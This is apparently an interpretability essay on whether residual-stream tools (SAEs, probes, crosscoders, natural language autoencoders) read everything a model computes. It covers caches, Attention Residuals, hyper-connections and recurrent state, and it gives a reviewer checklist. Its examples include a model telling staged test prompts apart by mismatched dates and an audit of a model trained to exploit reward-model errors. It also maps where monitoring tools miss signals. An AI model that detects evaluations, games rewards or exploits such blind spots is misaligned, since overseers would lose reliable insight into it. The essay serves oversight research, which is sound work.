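When a model generates text, it normally stores the keys and values of earlier positions at each layer in the key-value cache and computes a new residual stream only for the newest position. A tool that runs only during generation therefore gets one vector per layer at each step. But the attention heads after layer $l$ still read the prompt through the cache, so at step $t$ the vector $x_t^{l}$ forms a cut only together with the cached keys and values of all layers after $l$.

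The key-value cache contains no information that the stream lacks, because each layer computes its keys and values from the normalized stream with fixed weights. Qasim and colleagues recomputed the keys and values from recorded streams and got bit-identical results in five models with ordinary attention. Each of the six models in their study also generated the same 30 tokens with the cache as without it. A researcher who reads the stream at every position as the model processes it, starting with the first token of the prompt, does not need to decode the cache separately.

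Qasim and colleagues write that a single stream vector per token serves all layers, because software can recompute the keys and values at any depth from it. This could mislead a reviewer, since it is true only if the software also runs the layers in between at all positions. The keys of layer 20 are a projection of the stream that enters layer 20, and a tool that reads only the stream after layer 5 does not read that later stream.

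To save memory, 29 of the 34 layers in Gemma 3 4B attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens. When Qasim and colleagues recomputed these layers without the window's rules for position and masking, accuracy on the HellaSwag benchmark fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, which is about chance. The residual stream had not lost any information, but a correct reconstruction also needs those rules.

Other systems delete old cache entries to save memory. On two small Qwen models, five such methods reproduced at most 28% of the tokens that the full cache produced. If a developer tests a model with a full cache and deploys it with deletions, the residual streams recorded in testing do not describe the computation that runs for users.

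### The cut holds the information but not the later computation

The proof also works for $l = 0$, where $X^{0}$ is the list of token embeddings, so the prompt is also a cut. It contains all the information about the prompt that the model will use, but nobody would accept reading it as an explanation of what the model does with that information.

A cut does limit the information available to later layers, which cannot use a fact about the prompt if it is missing from $X^{l}$. But they can compute new things from the information in $X^{l}$, and a simple reader at layer $l$ may not detect the results.

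Here is a small example. A model receives a prompt with a system message and some emails. Let $a = 1$ if the system message gives the year as 2026 and $a = 0$ if it gives 2025. Let $b$ be the same for the date of the newest email. The model treats a mismatch as a sign that somebody staged the prompt as a test, so the quantity that matters is the exclusive-or of the two bits, $y = a \oplus b$, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose that after layer $l$ the stream at the last position is

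$$x = a\,u + b\,v + r$$

where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors and $r$ is a constant vector perpendicular to both. A linear probe can read $a$ along $u$ and $b$ along $v$ without error. If we leave out normalization, the MLP in layer $l+1$ can compute the mismatch with two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

| $a$ | $b$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
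|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A linear probe for $y$, trained on the stream after layer $l$ by logistic regression (the usual method), scores 50% when all four combinations are equally common. The average of $x$ is $\frac{1}{2}(u+v) + r$ both for prompts with a mismatch and for prompts without one, so no linear score can differ between the two groups on average. Logistic regression therefore puts no weight on $u$ or $v$ and gives every prompt a probability of one half. A researcher could get three of the four combinations right by choosing a threshold by hand, for instance by predicting a mismatch whenever $a + b$ is at least 1, but no linear probe gets all four right. One layer later, once the MLP has written $y$ to the stream along its own direction, a linear probe can score 100%.

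An SAE on the stream after layer $l$ would have the same difficulty. It could decode both years correctly, but it would have no feature such as "this prompt is staged", because the model has not computed that by layer $l$.

A nonlinear probe with two hidden units would find the mismatch at layer $l$, but the probe may have computed it rather than the model. A researcher could use a probe as powerful as the model to predict the model's output from the token embeddings, before the model has computed anything. A strong probe's success therefore does not show that the model has computed what the probe finds, although a weak probe can miss what the model is about to compute.

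### The same problem in a trained model

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from OthelloGPT's residual stream whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20% at every layer, while the error rate of nonlinear probes fell as low as 1.7%. To check whether the probes were computing the board themselves, the researchers also tested probes on a network with random weights. The nonlinear error rate there stayed above 25%, which is good evidence that training had put information about the board into the activations.

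The earlier linear probes had used the wrong labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) labelled each tile as belonging to the player about to move ("mine"), the opponent ("yours") or nobody. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with about 75% when the labels were black, white and empty. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found almost the same two figures.

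The colour of an occupied tile is the exclusive-or of two bits, up to the choice of labels: whether the tile is "mine", and whose turn it is. The nonlinear probe shows that the stream contained enough information to recover colour, but the linear probe largely missed it. OthelloGPT has no obvious need for absolute colour, though, since the legal moves depend only on which tiles belong to the player about to move. A linear reader can therefore miss information at a cut, but this case doesn't show one missing a model's decision.

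Negative results from linear probes need care for the same reason. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested whether the model stores the board more than once. A linear probe on the residual stream at the end of layer 5 scored 99.4%. The researchers then removed the directions it used and trained a new probe, which scored 33%, the level of chance. They concluded that the representation is unique. The test rules out a second copy that a linear probe can read, but not one in the form of an exclusive-or.

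### Results that never reach the stream

Some intermediate results exist only inside a component. In the example above, $h_2$ is 1 only when both years are 2026. The MLP uses $h_2$ to cancel part of $h_1$ and writes only the total to the stream. With just two input bits, a reader of the later stream could still recover $h_2$ as $(a + b - y)/2$.

In general, a researcher can't recover a real MLP's hidden values from what it adds to the stream. Llama's $W_{\text{down}}$ turns 14,336 hidden values into 4,096 outputs, so the hidden values can change in at least 10,240 independent directions without affecting the output. A researcher can recompute them from the MLP's input, but only by running the MLP's own weights, which makes the MLP a separate site to decode.

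The phrase "everything the model has computed" in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* is therefore too strong, taken literally. The model computes hidden values and attention scores, uses them, and discards them. This matters for safety when the model could write the same vector for different reasons, as with the two heads that would both have copied "Sally".

### Features that matter but do not explain the output

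The third premise can fail even where the tool works. *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* traced a group of features that are active inside parentheses, using the text "Copyright (C". It then switched these features off in a different prompt, about the programming language Lisp, where GPT-2 small had given a closing parenthesis a probability of 42.2%. The probability fell to roughly zero. Switching off a control group of the same size lowered it by only 3.0 percentage points.

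The chosen features clearly mattered, but when the author removed all the others, the output turned to nonsense. The post attributes this to activations too far from those the model normally receives, so the test doesn't measure how much of the explanation was missing. It does show that a few well-labelled features could not replace the residual stream.

Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, OthelloGPT often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where their probes could read the whole board correctly. They suspect that the model uses a simpler method when few tiles are empty. Editing the board representation still changed the predicted moves late in the game, so the model was still using it, but decoding it perfectly would not have fully explained those predictions.

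### Does it help that the stream is a sum?

John Hewitt's note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* questions the claim that the stream is linear, which people sometimes use to defend tools that read it. The claim doesn't specify what the stream is linear in. The stream is a weighted sum of earlier outputs, with every weight equal to 1, but a network without residual connections also computes such a sum, with weight 1 on the latest output and 0 on the others, and nobody calls that network linear. The matrix multiplication at the start of each MLP doesn't support the claim either, because nonlinear functions follow it.

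According to the note, the architecture therefore gives no reason in advance to trust the logit lens, additive edits or SAEs, and researchers should judge each method by its results. The note includes two qualifications: the last step is special because the logits are a linear function of the final vector, and residual connections may make it easier for training to find functions that respond well to additive changes.

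A defender of the bottleneck argument can reply that the first premise does not depend on linearity. The proof uses only the fact that each layer is a function of the stream before it, so the objection applies to the second premise, about what a tool can decode.

The sum is also useful for working backward. For any probe direction $w$,

$$w \cdot x_i^{l} = w \cdot x_i^{0} + \sum_{k=1}^{l} w \cdot \mathrm{attn}_i^{k} + \sum_{k=1}^{l} w \cdot \mathrm{mlp}_i^{k}$$

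where $\mathrm{attn}_i^{k}$ and $\mathrm{mlp}_i^{k}$ are the vectors that layer $k$ adds. This splits a reading exactly into contributions from individual components. Without residual connections there would be only one term, so I'd not treat the two kinds of network as equivalent for this purpose.

Nanda and colleagues used the sum this way to find where OthelloGPT gets its information about empty tiles. They passed each move's embedding through the OV circuits of the first layer's heads and compared the results with the probe's direction for "empty". The average cosine similarity was −0.862, so these heads write the information that a tile is no longer empty almost directly from the list of moves. The probe's accuracy on empty tiles rose from 76.8% before the first layer's attention to 98.9% just after it.

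The sum is much less useful for predicting how a change affects later layers. Nanda and colleagues made OthelloGPT treat a tile as belonging to the other player by adding a single vector to the stream at every layer. The predicted moves then had an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. This supports their interpretation of the direction, but because they edited every layer, it does not show that a change at one layer carries through the rest of the model predictably.

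### A checklist for residual-stream tools

A reviewer who meets the bottleneck argument can check the following points:

1. The tool ran at every token position, including the system prompt, any filler tokens and the text that the model generated. If it ran at only some positions, the claim names them.
2. The recording includes the positions that the model had already processed and stored in the cache, and the deployed system handles its cache in the same way as the tested one.
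3. The developer states the exact layer and whether the tool reads the stream before or after it.
4. The developer lists the attention and MLP layers after that point and gives evidence about what they compute, from readings at later layers or from experiments on the behaviour in question.
5. If the claim is that something is absent, the developer states what kind of reader looked for it. Where that reader was linear, a nonlinear probe has looked too, with a random network as a control.

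## Checking for architectures without a single residual stream

The residual stream of a standard transformer forms a cut because each layer receives the previous layer's stream and nothing else that depends on the prompt. Several recent models break this condition. To check a model, a reviewer can pick a layer $l$, read the code for all later layers, and list every prompt-dependent value they use that the model computed at or before layer $l$. Those values, taken at all token positions, form a cut. If the list has one vector per position, a residual-stream tool reads the whole cut. If the list has more, the tool must also read the additional vectors, or the developer must show that they don't matter.

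A model can have a single stream without using a plain sum. *Attention Residuals*, by Moonshot AI's Kimi Team, compares about a dozen residual designs and lists which earlier vectors each layer can access. In a highway network, a learned gate blends the old stream with the layer's output, and the next layer receives only the blend, so one vector per position still captures everything passed to later layers. DenseFormer gives each layer a weighted sum of all earlier outputs, with weights that differ between layers, so no single vector captures what all later layers receive.

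A reviewer can also test the list by copying the listed activations from one prompt into a run on another prompt of the same length, as Qasim and colleagues did for standard models. If the list is complete, the output probabilities match those of the first prompt exactly. A mismatch means something is missing from the list or the software has a bug. A match is weaker evidence, because a missing route may not have affected the output for those two prompts.

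### How Attention Residuals work

The Kimi Team criticize ordinary residual connections because a layer can reach earlier outputs only through their sum, so it can't selectively recover what the sum has lost. The bottleneck argument depends on layers having access only to this sum, and Attention Residuals remove that restriction.

Number the attention and MLP sublayers of a model $s = 1, 2, \dots$ in the order in which they run. Let $v_0$ be the token's embedding and $v_i$ the output of sublayer $i$ at the same position. The input to sublayer $s$ is then

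$$h_s = \sum_{i=0}^{s-1} \alpha_{s,i}\,v_i, \qquad \alpha_{s,i} = \frac{\exp\big(w_s \cdot N(v_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{s-1}\exp\big(w_s \cdot N(v_j)\big)}$$

where $N$ is RMSNorm and $w_s$ is a learned vector that belongs to sublayer $s$. In an ordinary transformer every $\alpha_{s,i}$ would be 1. Here the weights add up to 1, and they vary from token to token because the vectors $v_i$ do, although $w_s$ stays the same. In a 16-layer test model, the method lowered the validation loss from 1.766 to 1.737. With weights that were learned but identical for all inputs, the loss was 1.749, so roughly two fifths of the improvement came from letting the weights vary.

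In this full version, the cut after sublayer $s$ consists of all the stored outputs $v_0, \dots, v_s$ at every position. The mixture $h_s$ is not a cut, because later sublayers read the stored outputs again and weight them differently. Suppose the output of sublayer 10 encodes that the prompt is a test. Sublayer 30 might give this output a weight of 0.02 and sublayer 50 a weight of 0.6. An SAE on the input to sublayer 30 would receive this signal at a thirtieth of the strength that sublayer 50 does, and might miss it.

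Storing every output takes a lot of memory in large training runs, so the Kimi Team also designed a block version. It divides the sublayers into blocks and adds up the outputs within each block in the ordinary way:

$$b_0 = v_0, \qquad b_n = \sum_{i \in B_n} v_i$$

where $B_n$ is the set of sublayers in block $n$. A sublayer in block $n$ mixes $b_0, \dots, b_{n-1}$ with the partial sum of the outputs so far in its own block. (The first sublayer of a block has no partial sum yet.) The cut is therefore the embedding, the sums of all completed blocks and the current partial sum, again at every position. The Kimi Team found that about eight blocks keep most of the benefit.

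The change is easy to spot in the code. The function for one layer ordinarily takes and returns a single array of stream vectors, but in the Kimi Team's sample code it takes and returns a list of completed blocks and the partial sum. A tool built to record one array might save only the partial sum, which starts over at each block boundary. After the first sublayer of block 5, the partial sum contains that sublayer's output but not the outputs of the first four blocks.

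### Counting the vectors

A model with the shape of Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers (64 sublayers) and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The table shows how many vectors per token a tool must read to cover the cut after a given layer when such a model is divided into eight blocks of four layers.

| Cut after layer | Ordinary residuals | Eight blocks | Full Attention Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
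| 4 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 16 | 1 | 5 | 33 |
| 18 | 1 | 6 | 37 |
| 30 | 1 | 9 | 61 |
| 32 | 1 | 9 | 65 |

After layer 16, four blocks are complete, so the tool must read four block sums and the embedding. After layer 18, it must also read the partial sum of the fifth block. The 33 vectors in the last column are the kinds of output that an ordinary model sums in its residual stream after layer 16.

The difference is large for a tool that reads a single layer. After layer 16, this architecture has 20,480 numbers per token, compared with 4,096 in an ordinary model. A suite with a dictionary at every layer misses much less. If it reads the partial sum after each of the 32 layers, it also reads every block sum, because a block sum is the last partial sum of its block. Adding the embedding brings the total to 33 vectors per token, one more than the suite would read in an ordinary model.

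### Which models use them

Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses Attention Residuals. In its July 2026 announcement, Moonshot describes K3 as "built on our Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals", and the model card lists the same two components. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (Su, 2026) reports that K3 groups its 93 layers into eight blocks and that each sublayer selects from at most nine vectors. Each vector has 7,168 numbers, so the largest cut has 64,512 numbers per token.

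Other developers have adopted the design. The 80-billion-parameter model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses the block version with four layers per block, as in the table above.

Models in the same family can differ in whether they have a single residual stream, so a reviewer should check the code and configuration that come with the exact weights. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Sebastian Raschka writes that Attention Residuals were already part of Kimi Linear, K3's smaller predecessor. But on his separate page about the method, he writes that the released Kimi Linear checkpoint uses ordinary residual addition, and that Moonshot trained the version with Attention Residuals in a later experiment. That later model has 54 sublayers in nine blocks, so it has up to ten vectors to mix.

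### Easier or harder to interpret?

Researchers who discussed K3 online disagreed about what the change means for interpretability. Some saw a serious loss, because the single stream had given them one place to look that had to contain anything important. Others pointed out that the new weights show directly which earlier outputs a sublayer uses. Attention patterns between tokens have been useful for the same reason. A sceptic could answer that people already know what a token means, but they learn little from "layer 40 draws on block 3" until they have decoded block 3.

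The published weights have a readable structure. In the Kimi Team's 16-layer model, each sublayer gave the most weight to the output just before it. The embedding kept a noticeable weight at all depths, especially before attention, and a few sublayers drew on much earlier outputs. But these weights are averages over tokens, so a route that the model uses only on rare prompts might not show up in them.

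Su measured how widely the mixing weights spread in a 24-layer model. In the block version, the weights at the final mixing step were as spread out as an equal split among 3.6 of the nine vectors. The figure for the full version was 19.0 of 49 vectors, which is much harder to summarize. Su's own variant, which scores each vector using only a few of its coordinates, raised the block figure to 5.5 in one setting and lowered the validation loss by about 0.03. Developers who choose the variant with the lower loss may therefore get less informative weights.

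The reasons for the weights may be easier to find than the reasons for ordinary attention. Suppose an SAE rewrites $v_i$ as $\sum_k f_k d_k$ plus bias and error terms, where $d_k$ is the decoder vector of feature $k$. The score of $v_i$ then becomes

$$w_s \cdot N(v_i) = \frac{1}{\mathrm{rms}(v_i)}\sum_k f_k\,\big[(w_s \odot \gamma)\cdot d_k\big] + \dots$$

where $\mathrm{rms}(v_i)$ is the root mean square of $v_i$, and the omitted terms come from the bias and the error. The bracket is a fixed number for each feature, so an analyst can list the features that make sublayer $s$ favour an output. In an ordinary attention head, the score depends on pairs of features, because the query also varies with the prompt. K3's learned vectors may simplify the job further: by an entropy measure, Su found that they use on average the equivalent of about 603 of their 7,168 coordinates. That figure describes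 the weights alone, and an unusually large activation in one of the other coordinates could still matter.

I think losing the single target is a real but manageable problem for a developer who claims that a model contains no sign of some concept, because a suite that covers every layer needs few additions. It does need new dictionaries, since the public suites in the coverage tables are for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and none of their dictionaries will fit K3. Crosscoders look like a natural choice because they already read several vectors at once.

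### Hyper-connections

Hyper-connections keep several residual streams side by side. Raschka reports that DeepSeek V4 uses a version called manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), in which the developer restricts how the streams may mix. If the rows of a matrix $H$ are the $m$ streams at one position, a sublayer $f$ updates them as

$$H' = AH + b^{\top} f(aH)$$

Here $a$ is a row of weights that combines the streams into one input, $b$ is a row of weights that distributes the output among them, and $A$ mixes the streams with each other. All three can depend on the input.

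The cut consists of all $m$ streams at every position. It is wider than an ordinary stream but doesn't grow with depth. With the typical $m = 4$ and a stream width of 4,096, a tool must read 16,384 numbers per token after any layer.

A tool that reads only the average of the streams can miss information that later sublayers use. If one stream contains a vector $u$ and another contains $-u$, they cancel in the average, but a later sublayer that weights the first stream more heavily can still use $u$. An SAE can avoid this by treating the four streams as one long vector, but its decoder vectors are then four times as long.

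### Per-layer embeddings

Google's Gemma 3n gives each layer its own small embedding of the current token, in addition to the embedding at the start of the model. A later layer can therefore use the token's identity even if the stream no longer contains it, so the stream alone is not a cut. If the extra embeddings were the only change, the stream and the list of tokens together would be a cut, and a reviewer already has the tokens.

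These per-layer embeddings depend only on the token at each position, so the model can't use them to send a conclusion from layer 5 directly to layer 25. This limits what a tool misses if it reads only the residual stream. But the embeddings do give later layers information about the token, so it would be false to claim that those layers have no access to a particular word. An attribution graph for such a model also needs a separate starting point for each layer's embedding, or it will attribute information from the embeddings to the stream.

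In Gemma 3n, the top layers also reuse keys and values from middle layers instead of computing their own. A result from the middle of the model could therefore reach the top layers even if the stream at a cut in the upper part of the model no longer contains it. For such a cut, the list must include the shared keys and values at every position. A tool that also reads the stream entering those middle layers covers the same information, because the model computes the shared keys and values from that stream.

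Gemma Scope 2 does not help here, since its dictionaries are for the Gemma 3 models and not for Gemma 3n.

### Recurrent state

Linear-attention and state-space layers replace the growing key-value cache with a recurrent state of fixed size, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains. In the simplest form of linear attention, the state is a matrix that the model updates at each token:

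$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t^{\top} z_t, \qquad \text{output}_t = q_t S_t$$

where $q_t$, $k_t$ and $z_t$ are the query, key and value at position $t$.

K3's released configuration has 69 layers with a recurrent state and 24 that attend to all earlier tokens, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). K3's update to the recurrent state is more complicated than the one above. The serving project SGLang describes a state that the model overwrites in place, with learned gates for each channel.

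A recurrent layer computes its state at position $t$ from the vectors that enter it at positions 1 to $t$. The vectors between two layers therefore still form a cut, as long as the tool has read them at every position from the first token on. During generation, a tool that reads only the newest token must also read the states of all recurrent layers after the cut, just as it must read the cached keys and values of all attention layers after the cut.

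The state is harder to decode than a cache. With a cache, a researcher who starts recording late can still inspect the keys and values of each earlier token. In the simple update above, swapping two earlier key-value pairs leaves $S_t$ unchanged, so a researcher can't tell from the matrix which token contributed what. Qwen-Scope's SAEs do not read this state. If a system resumes a conversation from a saved state, a reviewer should ask whether the tool ran on the original text.

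A newer release can change these sites again. According to Raschka, K3.1 Pro replaced the 24 full attention layers with layers in which a learned indexer selects up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query. The coverage table needs a separate row for the indexer's scores.

### Expert routers

The router in a mixture-of-experts layer computes its scores from the vector that enters the layer, so it adds no new path around the residual stream. The model discards these scores after use, as it does attention scores. K3 selects 16 of 896 experts for each token and also runs two shared experts.

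One exception is a mixture-of-experts system that limits how many tokens an expert can process in a batch and skips the rest. Other users' texts in the same batch can then change which experts a token gets, and a reviewer can't find the cause in that token's own text. A reviewer should ask whether the deployed system has such a limit.

A tool can read which experts the router selected in a mixture-of-experts layer without a trained dictionary, because the selection is a short list of expert numbers for each token. The list doesn't show why the router chose those experts or what each one does. A transcoder that replaces the whole layer has to imitate both the router and the experts, so a good match on common text is weak evidence that it will also match on prompts that activate rarely used experts.

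### Vision encoders

Many language models now accept images, which a separate network, the vision encoder, first turns into vectors. In Gemma 3 4B, the encoder divides an image into 4,096 patches and pools the results into 256 image tokens, which join the text tokens at the start of the language model. The image can influence the answer only through those 256 vectors, so the language model's residual stream is still a cut. Image tokens can attend to later image tokens, but this doesn't affect a cut that includes all positions. SGLang describes a similar route for K3, in which a small projector maps the encoder's output into the shared embedding space.

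A cut through the text stream alone is incomplete if later layers also read the encoder's output directly. In Flamingo, an earlier model from DeepMind, extra attention layers at several depths read the image features directly. The cut for such a model has to include the image features as well as the text stream.

Even where the cut still exists, tools for the language model don't explain what the image encoder did. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained a transcoder for every MLP in Gemma 3 4B's language model and built attribution graphs that start from the image tokens. For the encoder they used only attention rollout, which multiplied the attention patterns of the most focused heads in each of the last few layers to estimate which parts of the image contributed to each token. This produces a heat map of where the encoder attended, but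 doesn't show what it extracted there or what its MLPs computed.

Yang and colleagues checked their circuits by changing features and observing the output, but only in a version of the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs. The results therefore support their account of this replacement model more directly than their account of Gemma itself. A coverage table for this work would list the language model's MLPs as replaced, the attention patterns in the encoder's last few layers as partly read, and the rest of the encoder as untouched.

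## Reading a dictionary at every layer

A common way to cover a whole model is to train a separate SAE on the residual stream after each layer. For a given prompt, the SAEs produce a list of active features at every layer and token position. A reviewer might see that a feature for plural subjects is missing from the list after layer 17 and present after layer 18. Layer 18 must have changed the stream to make the feature appear, but the two lists don't show what the layer computed.

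*Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* tried to connect the features in each layer's dictionary to those in the next by switching off one feature at a time, recording how the next layer's features changed, and keeping the largest effects as links. The post calls the result the "what" and "where" of the model's processing. A researcher still has to study the attention and MLP layers that wrote a feature to learn the "how".

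The post's controls show that such chains can easily mislead. One chain seemed to concern acronyms. Removing it from the prompt "Foreign Direct Investment (F" lowered the probability of "DI" by 80.7 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for a control chain of the same size. Two other chains seemed to concern words beginning with C. Removing either from "According to a new report from C" eliminated the most likely continuation, "NET", but so did removing the control chains. The acronym label therefore has much better support than the C-word labels.

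### One concept in many dictionaries

Separately trained SAEs don't share a numbering, so researchers have to work out which features correspond. In GPT-2 small, for example, feature 953 in one dictionary affects feature 7780 in the next. One of the C-word chains has a feature at each of ten consecutive layers, so what may be a single concept has ten dictionary entries. Adding up the features in all the dictionaries therefore overstates how many concepts a suite covers.

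Residual connections explain much of this duplication, because a vector that one layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim et al., 2025) found that many strongly linked features in image models have similar decoder vectors, which fits this explanation.

When a feature has no match in the next layer, the model may have removed the concept, or the next SAE may have failed to learn it or split it among several features. A reviewer can check by training a probe for the concept on the next layer's residual stream. If the probe detects the concept, it is still present and the SAE missed or split it.

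A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by using one set of features for several layers. For a set of layers $S$, it computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l \in S} x^{l} W_{\text{enc}}^{l} + b\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^{l} = f\,W_{\text{dec}}^{l} + b^{l}$$

Each feature has one activation and a separate decoder vector for each layer, and the length of that vector shows how strongly the feature contributes there. When Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues plotted these lengths, most features peaked at one layer, but many had substantial lengths across most or all layers. They pointed out that several layers might build such a feature together, or one layer might create it and later ones amplify it, but the plot can't show which.

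An ordinary crosscoder also makes it hard to tell at which layer the model formed a concept. Gemma Scope 2's crosscoder for the 27B model reads layers 16, 31, 40 and 53. A feature could be active because of a computation in layer 35 and still help reconstruct layer 16 by predicting that computation's inputs. A reviewer who saw the feature's contribution at layer 16 might wrongly conclude that the model had already formed the concept by then. The causal variants prevent this, but no variant with these four layers reads the stream between them.

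### What the errors contain

For their image models, Kim and colleagues selected SAEs that left less than 15% of the variance in the stream unexplained. Variance measures squared length, so at 15% the typical error vector is still about 39% as long as the activation's typical distance from its average.

Researchers have tested what these errors do in Gemma 2 2B, using Gemma Scope's SAEs. The model had to choose a plural verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". They scored each intervention on a scale where 1 is the intact model's performance and 0 is its performance with every feature and error replaced by an average value. Replacing only the last token's errors with average values, in all but the last two layers, reduced the score to 0.13. The model evidently relied on information that the SAEs had not decoded.

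The researchers then kept the errors averaged and restored some features to their original values:

- Restoring the most important feature in layer 18, which represents plural subjects, did not help.
- Restoring 25 features from layer 18 raised the score to about 0.6.
- With layer 19 included, the score reached 0.8 to 0.9.
- When they restored features from layers 16 to 21, as few as three were enough for full performance.

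Much of the errors' effect therefore passed through features that later SAEs could decode. The errors in layers 14 to 17, which mattered most, may have contained unfinished steps towards those features, or complete features that the SAEs had never learned. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. It suggests that a suite of SAEs covering every layer can detect some of what a single SAE misses, but no set of restored features made up for losing the final layer's error.

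These results are preliminary and cover one grammatical task. The researchers tested only the one-third of sentences on which the model was most confident. A circuit of about 1,000 features and errors scored 0.53 on average. It worked well on roughly half of these sentences and failed almost completely on the rest, so the average is not typical of either group.

Each separate SAE reads the model's actual stream, so errors don't build up from one dictionary to the next. Kamath and colleagues chose separate SAEs for this reason when they extended attribution graphs to attention. The two alternatives they tried accumulated so much error across layers that error nodes dominated the graphs.

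### Why links across an MLP are local

The disadvantage of that choice is that links between features become harder to generalize. Kamath and colleagues split each link between adjacent layers into parts that pass through attention, the MLP and the residual connection. At a single token position, if we leave out attention and normalization, the link from feature $u$ to feature $v$ in the next dictionary is approximately

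$$f_u\,d_u \cdot e_v \;+\; f_u\,d_u\,J\,e_v$$

where $f_u$ is the activation of $u$, $d_u$ its decoder vector and $e_v$ the encoder vector of $v$. The first term comes from the residual connection. The second comes from the MLP, and $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the MLP's output with respect to its input. $J$ depends on which hidden units are active, so it changes from prompt to prompt.

Suppose one hidden unit computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1.5)$ from two features $a$ and $b$, and the feature we want to explain equals $h$.

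| $a$ | $b$ | $h$ | Link from $a$ (activation × slope) | Actual fall in $h$ if we remove $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the first prompt, the link is twice as large as the actual effect of removing $a$. The second prompt has no link, although the weights are the same. Neither row alone would show a researcher that the unit needs both inputs.

A transcoder could represent this unit as its own feature, with fixed weights of 1 from $a$ and $b$ and a bias of −1.5. The nonlinearity would then be inside the feature instead of on the link. An SAE on the stream after the MLP has no feature for this intermediate step, so its links have to pass through the MLP.

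A linear description can fit a model almost perfectly on one prompt and still reveal little about how it handles others. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) holds the normalization, the attention softmax and the nonlinear part of the MLP's gate fixed, then reproduces the output embedding for a given input nearly exactly with a linear map, but each input needs its own map.

Some links are stable over a wider range. *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* scaled one feature up and down and found an almost linear response in a feature of the next layer, with a single jump. The test covered only one pair of features in a small model, so researchers would have to repeat it for any link a safety argument relies on.

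### Circuits from per-layer dictionaries

Kim and colleagues nonetheless built circuits from per-layer SAEs in three vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them as tokens. They call the result a residual replacement model. It reads the residual stream at every layer but does not replace the attention or MLP layers, because the links in its circuits come from gradients through the original computation.

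To measure a link from feature $u$ to feature $d$ in the next layer, they used

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u_0)$$

where $m$ is the score of the image's class, relative to the average class, and $u_0$ is the median activation of $u$. They chose the most important features in the last layer, then the features in the layer before with the strongest links to those, and so on back to the first layer. They also averaged each feature over all image patches to keep the graphs small.

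The researchers tested the method on 1,500 ImageNet images. Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that remains when only the circuit is active, averaged over circuits of different sizes. Causality is how much the circuit's later features weaken, on average, when they remove the earlier ones.

| Circuit | Faithfulness, standard ViT | Faithfulness, DINOv2 | Faithfulness, CLIP | Causality, standard ViT |
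|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% | 35.6% |
| Features chosen by total effect | 64.9% | 58.9% | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| Features chosen by their links | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% | 48.6% |
| The same, with corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% | 54.5% |

The gradient correction, which prunes and rescales the paths that gradients take backward through the model, produced the largest improvement in all three models, so the raw derivatives were evidently a poor guide to which features mattered. The causality scores are less impressive, since even random circuits scored 35.6%. The results therefore support the choice of features more strongly than the individual links between them.

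The circuits were still useful. In the freight car circuit, the model relied on a feature for graffiti, which often appears on freight cars in ImageNet. Kim and colleagues switched off such features in seven classes and measured how well the model distinguished pictures of the real object from pictures with only the misleading cue. The score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ordinary accuracy barely changed (0.849 to 0.848). A method that analysed each class's whole training set reached 0.917.

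Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures attention and MLPs only indirectly and does not explain what these components do. Averaging over patches also loses track of which patch supplied the information. That loss may be acceptable when classifying an image, but in a language model it could hide whether an instruction came from the user or from a retrieved document.

### Descriptions instead of features

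A natural language autoencoder (NLA) reads the same kind of activation as an SAE but describes it in ordinary text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) builds one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a short description. The second turns the description back into an activation, and training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original. On three Claude models, the reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

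An NLA's text can express ideas that have no feature in a dictionary. In one test, an auditing agent investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to exploit known errors in reward models, which score answers during training. The NLA's descriptions identified the model's individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, as examples of reward-model bias. An SAE at the same layer had features for the habits but none for the bias. Without access to the training data, agents could find the root cause using the NLA, but not reliably using SAEs.

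But the descriptions often contain false statements about the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred at several tokens. They also warn that the first copy could infer something the activation doesn't contain, and that nobody can trace a statement to a particular part of the activation. An SAE feature has a known encoder vector, so a researcher can at least check what produced its activation.

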